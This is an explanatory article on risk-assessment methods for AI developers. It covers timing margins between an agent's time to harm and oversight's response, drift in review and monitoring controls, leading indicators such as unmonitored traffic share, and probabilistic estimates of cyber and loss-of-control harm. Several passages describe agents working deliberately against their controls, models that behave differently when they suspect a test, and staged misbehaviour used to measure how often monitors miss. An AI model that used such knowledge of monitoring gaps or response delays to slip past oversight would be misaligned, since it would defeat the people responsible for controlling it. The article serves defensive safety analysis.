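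The register records only that the city assessed the software's effects on fundamental rights. The assessment, which the researchers obtained, contained no error rate and described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

The city could easily get this number by having experts recheck a random sample of past decisions. If they found no errors in 300 decisions, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 1 per cent. The chance of an AI catastrophe is difficult to estimate because there are no past cases to count, but the city had past decisions to check and nobody had counted the errors in them.

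### Stop commands that arrive too late

For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues reduced the company to three controllers (a safety oversight team, a software engineer and the coding agent) acting on the company's code. They listed 22 unsafe control actions. A language model then generated about 250 loss scenarios, which a second copy of the model grouped into 35 types.

In one of the unsafe control actions, the oversight team stops the agent only after it has produced something harmful. This can happen without any failure, since the alert may wait in a queue or the person who sees it may need someone else's approval. Stopping a well-behaved agent is also listed as unsafe, because too many false alarms could make staff slower to act on a real one.

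Carlucci and colleagues include the constraint that oversight must detect and intervene in less time than the agent's "operational velocity". As worded, this compares a time with a speed. Engineers could test a version that compares two times:

margin = time to harm − (time to alert + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose an agent could cause serious harm within 10 minutes of a bad change taking effect. Staff receive the alert after 30 minutes, take 15 minutes to decide, and need another minute to stop the agent. These numbers are invented, although OpenAI has reported a review delay of about 30 minutes for its internal coding agents.

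| What the company changes | Time to harm | Total response time | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 minutes | 46 minutes | −36 minutes |
| Staff decide at once | 10 minutes | 31 minutes | −21 minutes |
| The alert arrives after 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 18 minutes | −8 minutes |
| Both of these | 10 minutes | 3 minutes | +7 minutes |
| The agent's changes take effect only after an hour | 70 minutes | 46 minutes | +24 minutes |

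Neither giving staff more authority to act nor alerting them faster helps enough by itself. Holding back the agent's changes works even if nobody responds faster, although it makes the agent less useful. Carlucci and colleagues recommend measures of this kind, either slowing the agent or holding its output until oversight catches up.

The company can calculate this margin without knowing how likely the agent is to misbehave. It can measure its response time in unannounced drills. The time to harm is harder to establish, because it depends on what the agent can reach and on scenarios that staff may not have thought of.

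An average response time can also hide late responses. If nine responses take 4 minutes each and one takes 44, the average is 8 minutes, below the limit of 10, but one response in ten is too late. The company should therefore track the share of responses that arrive in time.

### Controls that weaken without failing

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed the third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). Analysts describe work as a set of linked activities, such as writing code and reviewing it. For each activity they note its inputs and outputs, what must be true before it starts, what resources it uses, what regulates it, and what time limits apply. They then ask what happens when several activities vary at once, each within its acceptable range. Together, these ordinary variations can produce a harmful result, called "resonance".

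Carlucci and colleagues used six activities and found four patterns:

- **Controls drift together.** Under pressure to work faster, staff grant more exceptions and remove alerts that have never caught anything, while the number of changes to review keeps growing.
- **A new model arrives overnight.** The monitoring is still set up for the old one.
- **The agent's work becomes the standard.** Its code and tests accumulate until reviewers are judging new work against the agent's own earlier choices.
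- **Explanations shape reviews.** Reviewers read the agent's account of a change along with the code, so they tend to check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently.

Drift matters for any calculation that treats controls as separate layers. If the same pressure doubles the miss rate of each of three independent controls, eight times as many problems get past all three.

These patterns are still hypotheses. FRAM analysts normally observe how people actually work, while Carlucci and colleagues had documents about how work is supposed to happen. FRAM also assumes that variation comes from people and systems doing their best, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately works against its controls. The researchers discarded two other patterns. One was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other was an ordinary software quality problem.

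### Indicators for an AI developer

A company could check for drift with figures from its own operations. Carlucci and colleagues propose several, which work as leading indicators because each one tracks an assumption behind a control:

| Indicator | Type of scale | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agent activity that the company monitors | Ratio | The unmonitored part may be the riskiest |
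| Time from alert to intervention | Ratio | An average can hide late responses |
| Volume of agents' code changes compared with reviewers' capacity | Ratio | Capacity depends on how long a proper review takes |
| Number and age of exceptions to the access rules | Ratio | One broad exception may matter more than 20 narrow ones |
| Quality of a sample of reviews | Ordinal if people grade it, ratio if it is the share of known faults found | Graders may disagree, and known faults may be easier to find than unknown ones |

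OpenAI has reported monitoring about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic. A fall of just 0.1 percentage points, to 99.8 per cent, would double the unmonitored share. The risk would not necessarily double, because risk also depends on what the agents were doing in the unmonitored sessions.

Review load shows why the choice of indicator matters. Suppose ten reviewers have 400 hours a week between them, and a proper review takes an hour. If agents submit 300 changes a week, the load is 75 per cent of capacity. If they submit 900, it is 225 per cent, and reviewers can keep up only by cutting each review to about 27 minutes. If they do, a company that tracks only the share of changes reviewed would report 100 per cent in both cases.

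Carlucci and colleagues do not rank the hazards they found. They say that estimating severity and likelihood requires operating data that only the companies have, and that guessing from public documents would give a false impression of precision.

### Putting probabilities on harm

Other researchers think that rough estimates are better than none. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, have assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. For each, assessors describe how harm could come about and split the path into steps. A simple case is

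*P*(harm) = *P*(capability exists) × *P*(misuse, if it exists) × *P*(harm, if misused).

Assessors choose one of nine likelihood bands, ranging from at least one in ten to less than one in a trillion, and one of six severity bands. A table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9, and a report card shows the highest level for each group of scenarios.

Broad probability bands suit this kind of evidence. If each of the three steps has a probability of one in ten, multiplying them gives one in 1,000. But if each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the true value could be anywhere from about one in 37 to one in 27,000.

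Reporting the highest level prevents an average from hiding a severe risk. However, extra scenarios can raise the result but never lower it, so a thorough team may report a higher risk than a hasty one for the same system. The levels are ordinal, as in any risk matrix.

The organisation SaferAI has gone further and estimated annual damage in dollars. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine types of cyberattack. For each, the expected damage per year is

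attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

The researchers first estimated these values without AI, using past cases and threat reports. They then asked how the values would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular benchmark tasks. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one type of attack, discussed their differences and answered again. For the other eight types, the researchers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to play five different experts, and a human expert looked for implausible answers. A Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates into a range for total damage.

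The AI of autumn 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models and reduced it in the other two, which covered ransomware against large companies and espionage by the most capable attackers. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could hinder skilled attackers, but the researchers also found a statistical cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and left out rare, very large losses, which lowered the average even where they expected little change.

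Murray and colleagues could compare human and simulated experts on one model, which covered ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The two groups' probability estimates differed by less than 6 per cent on average. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. Because the formula multiplies these quantities, the total would be about 37 times lower if all three were 70 per cent lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in places.

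Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They think the models are useful for making comparisons and for showing experts exactly where they disagree. The comparisons also call for some caution, because an artefact of the estimation method made the decrease larger in two of the nine models.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a similar formula to compare the danger thresholds that AI companies have set for themselves. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The top of that range is ten times the bottom, even before the calculation accounts for AI. They call their other values illustrative, and for biological weapons they conclude that the evidence is too limited to support a number.

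Researchers can also ask experts for the final probability directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 per cent or more for 18 of 24 types of AI risk. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. It will take a long time to test these estimates against events. If each of the 18 risks had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, there would still be a 15 per cent chance that none of them did.

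### Why loss of control is harder to quantify

Carlucci and colleagues accept that SaferAI's approach can work for cyberattacks but think it fails for loss of control. The disagreement is not between rival camps, since Jakub Kryś of SaferAI is a co-author of both papers. They give three reasons:

- **There is no agreed way to divide the path to harm into steps.** SaferAI could use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, but loss of control has no equivalent.
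- **There is no base rate.** No catastrophic loss of control has occurred.
- **Tests of how inclined a model is to misbehave are immature.** A result may not carry over to real use, especially if the model suspects a test.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, raises a related problem. Classical PRA works best when engineers can specify in advance how a system might fail, but a general-purpose AI system can do too many things in too many settings for them to do this.

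The lack of agreed steps is the easiest of the three problems to work on. Nuclear engineers already put unsafe control actions into fault trees, and an AI developer could do the same with a late stop command. Gradual drift fits fault trees less well, because it may have no single event to start the tree.

A record with no catastrophes only weakly limits how frequent they could be. If five companies had each used such agents for two years without a catastrophe, the record would cover ten company-years. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 30 per cent per company per year, which is far too high to be reassuring.

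### What incident data from 2026 add

Smaller incidents are now common enough to count. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists incident reports among the evidence that risk models should use. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its monitoring of internal coding agents had led to about 1,000 moderate-severity escalations in five months. That is about 200 a month, so if the incidents were independent, a 20 per cent change from one month to the next would probably be more than chance. But the number could rise because staff used the agents more or made the monitoring more sensitive.

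These counts weaken the objection about base rates without removing it. Suppose a company has 2,400 escalations a year, one in 1,000 of them would cause serious harm if nobody intervened, and 1 per cent of interventions come too late. The expected rate of serious harm is

2,400 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.024 per year,

or about once in 42 years. If only one escalation in 100,000 were that dangerous, it would be about once in 4,200 years. The company can count its escalations and time its interventions, but it has to guess how many would have become serious. The calculation also leaves out incidents that the monitors missed.

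Companies can estimate how much their monitors miss by instructing an agent to misbehave and checking whether the monitors catch it, and some already run such tests. If the monitors caught 45 of 50 staged incidents, the estimate from the 1,000 escalations would be about 1,100 real incidents, provided the staged ones were no easier to spot. The quality of follow-up also matters, and Anthropic has said that it did not evaluate how well its investigations after deployment catch the behaviour of misaligned models.

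Unlike OpenAI's count, the cybersecurity test of Mythos 5 has a clear denominator, but it covers only one task. Neither shows how often a small incident would grow into a catastrophe.

### What the rules require

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and assess catastrophic risk, including the risk from using their own models internally. Anterola and colleagues put the law's threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to Carlucci and colleagues, developers must also summarise the risks from internal use every quarter, protect whistleblowers, and report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat.

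These deadlines suit a slow control loop. A report filed after 24 hours cannot help stop an agent that needs 10 minutes to do harm, but a regulator could use it to change the rules or warn other companies.

The EU code comes closer to requiring numbers. Companies that sign it agree to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define the term and that experts have not agreed on its meaning. A signatory could apparently use anything from a dollar estimate to a table of risk levels, and a regulator would struggle to compare the results.

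Neither set of rules generally requires the operating figures that Carlucci and colleagues propose. Publishing all the figures could expose weak points, so they suggest that companies publish aggregates and give the full data to a designated auditor in confidence.

The auditor would also need common definitions. The 30-minute review delay in the public documents is measured from the end of an interaction with the agent, but some agents work for hours or even a day on one task. A company that measured from the harmful action instead could report a much longer delay for the same performance.
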